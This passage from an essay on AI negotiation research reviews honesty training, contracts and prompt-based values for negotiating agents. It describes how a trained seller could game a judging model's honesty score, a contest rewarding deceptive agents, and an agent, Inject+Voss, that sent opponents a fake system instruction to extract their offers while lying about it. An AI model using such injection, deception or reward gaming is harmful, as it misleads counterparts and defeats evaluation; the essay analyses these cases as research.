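Abdulhai and colleagues write that this came without a significant sacrifice in task performance, but the PPO model's task reward was almost a quarter lower than the base model's. It isn't clear that honesty caused the loss. The KTO model trained only to succeed at the task also scored 0.40, so the training itself may have made these models worse sellers, whatever they were rewarded for. It may be possible to make a model more honest without lowering its task reward much, since the supervised model kept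 the full task reward and reduced misalignment by about 40%.

A more serious doubt is that the same measure served as both the reward and the test. RL reinforces any habit that lowers the score, even one that only exploits a weakness in the measure. A seller could add true but trivial details to dilute a lie, or find phrases that lead the judging model to overestimate what a buyer would understand. The human ratings can't rule this out if people rated only ordinary conversations, because a judging model that agrees with people about those may still misjudge messages from a model trained on its scores. A stronger test would be to ask people what they believed after talking to the trained model, or to check its statements about each feature against the facts.

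It is also unclear whether the honesty training would carry over to other negotiations, such as dividing books and hats, because the reported results come from the same house task used in training. The results don't show how an honest negotiator would fare against a dishonest one either, because the simulated buyer was a naive listener with no instructions to deceive.

A designer can also reward deception directly. In ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, a competition for negotiating programs, entrants design an agent that earns credit both for the agreement it reaches and for how well it deceives its opponent. An agent trained for that competition would become more deceptive because deception is rewarded, so its behaviour would be little evidence of what a reward for winning produces by itself.

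### Changing the rules instead

The designer can also leave the agents selfish and let them sign contracts. In 2022, Phillip Christoffersen and colleagues proposed letting agents agree on binding transfers of reward before they play. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, a contract might require a player who defects alone to give t points to the other.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
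|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | t |
| Defect | 5 − t | 1 |

If t is greater than 2, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. Signing is then the selfish choice, as it is with a contract that commits both players to cooperating. At t = 3, a player who cooperates with a defector gets 3 points, while the defector gets 2. An agent trained to value the sum of both scores is not protected against defectors in this way.

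This makes contracts a better answer to exploitation than kindness, provided that someone can observe defection and enforce the payment. It is easy to specify a payment for a missed delivery, but harder to specify one for a misleading remark about a reservation price, which may not even be false. Contracts also leave the agents' motives unchanged, so cooperation can end where the contract does, as it did for Zhu and colleagues' agents. A learned value could in principle still guide an agent where no contract applies, but the experiments on transfer give only modest support for this.

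### Values in the instructions

With language models, a cheaper option is to describe the desired behaviour in a prompt. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026) tested many such prompts in a competition modelled on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments. In it, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then played 180,098 games against one another. The agents haggled over the price of a used item, such as a chair or table, or negotiated rental and employment contracts with several terms.

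GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness in pursuing one's own. The researchers estimated how each was related to an agent's results:

Y = β₀ + β₁ · warmth + β₂ · dominance + ε

where Y is a result such as points earned, and ε is whatever the two ratings don't explain.

Across all games, warmer agents earned more points, created more joint value and left their partners more satisfied. This advantage came from reaching more deals. In games that ended in agreement, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more. For example, an agent that earns 52 points per deal and reaches a deal 90% of the time averages almost 47 points per game, while one that earns 60 per deal but reaches a deal only 70% of the time averages 42.

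Refusals determined the results here, as they did when Chawla and colleagues trained agents against stubborn partners. MIT Sloan (2026), the business school where most of the researchers work, describes an agent called The Art of the Deal, whose instructions demanded ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to win much for itself.

The study compares prompts that participants wrote themselves, so warmth was not assigned at random. Those who wrote warm prompts may also have given their agents better advice on other matters. The contest also counted the partner's satisfaction in its ranking, which gave participants a reason to make their agents pleasant. Language models rated this satisfaction, although in a separate check their ratings correlated moderately with human ratings (0.58).

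Warmth is also different from honesty or concern for others. One successful agent, Therapist 2.0, was instructed to build rapport above all else, but also to use what it learned from listening "to get every drop of value you can". Another, Inject+Voss, sent its opponents a fake system instruction to list their offers, from opening to final, and falsely assured them that it would not see the answers. It was among the best agents at winning value for itself, but in the bottom 12% for opponents' satisfaction. Each negotiation was a single encounter, so dissatisfied opponents had no chance to refuse to deal with it again.

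Instructions can also fail when following them lowers the agent's payoff. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tests language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. The games were set in explicitly moral contexts where the right action conflicted with the agent's own payoff. The models often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so left them worse off.
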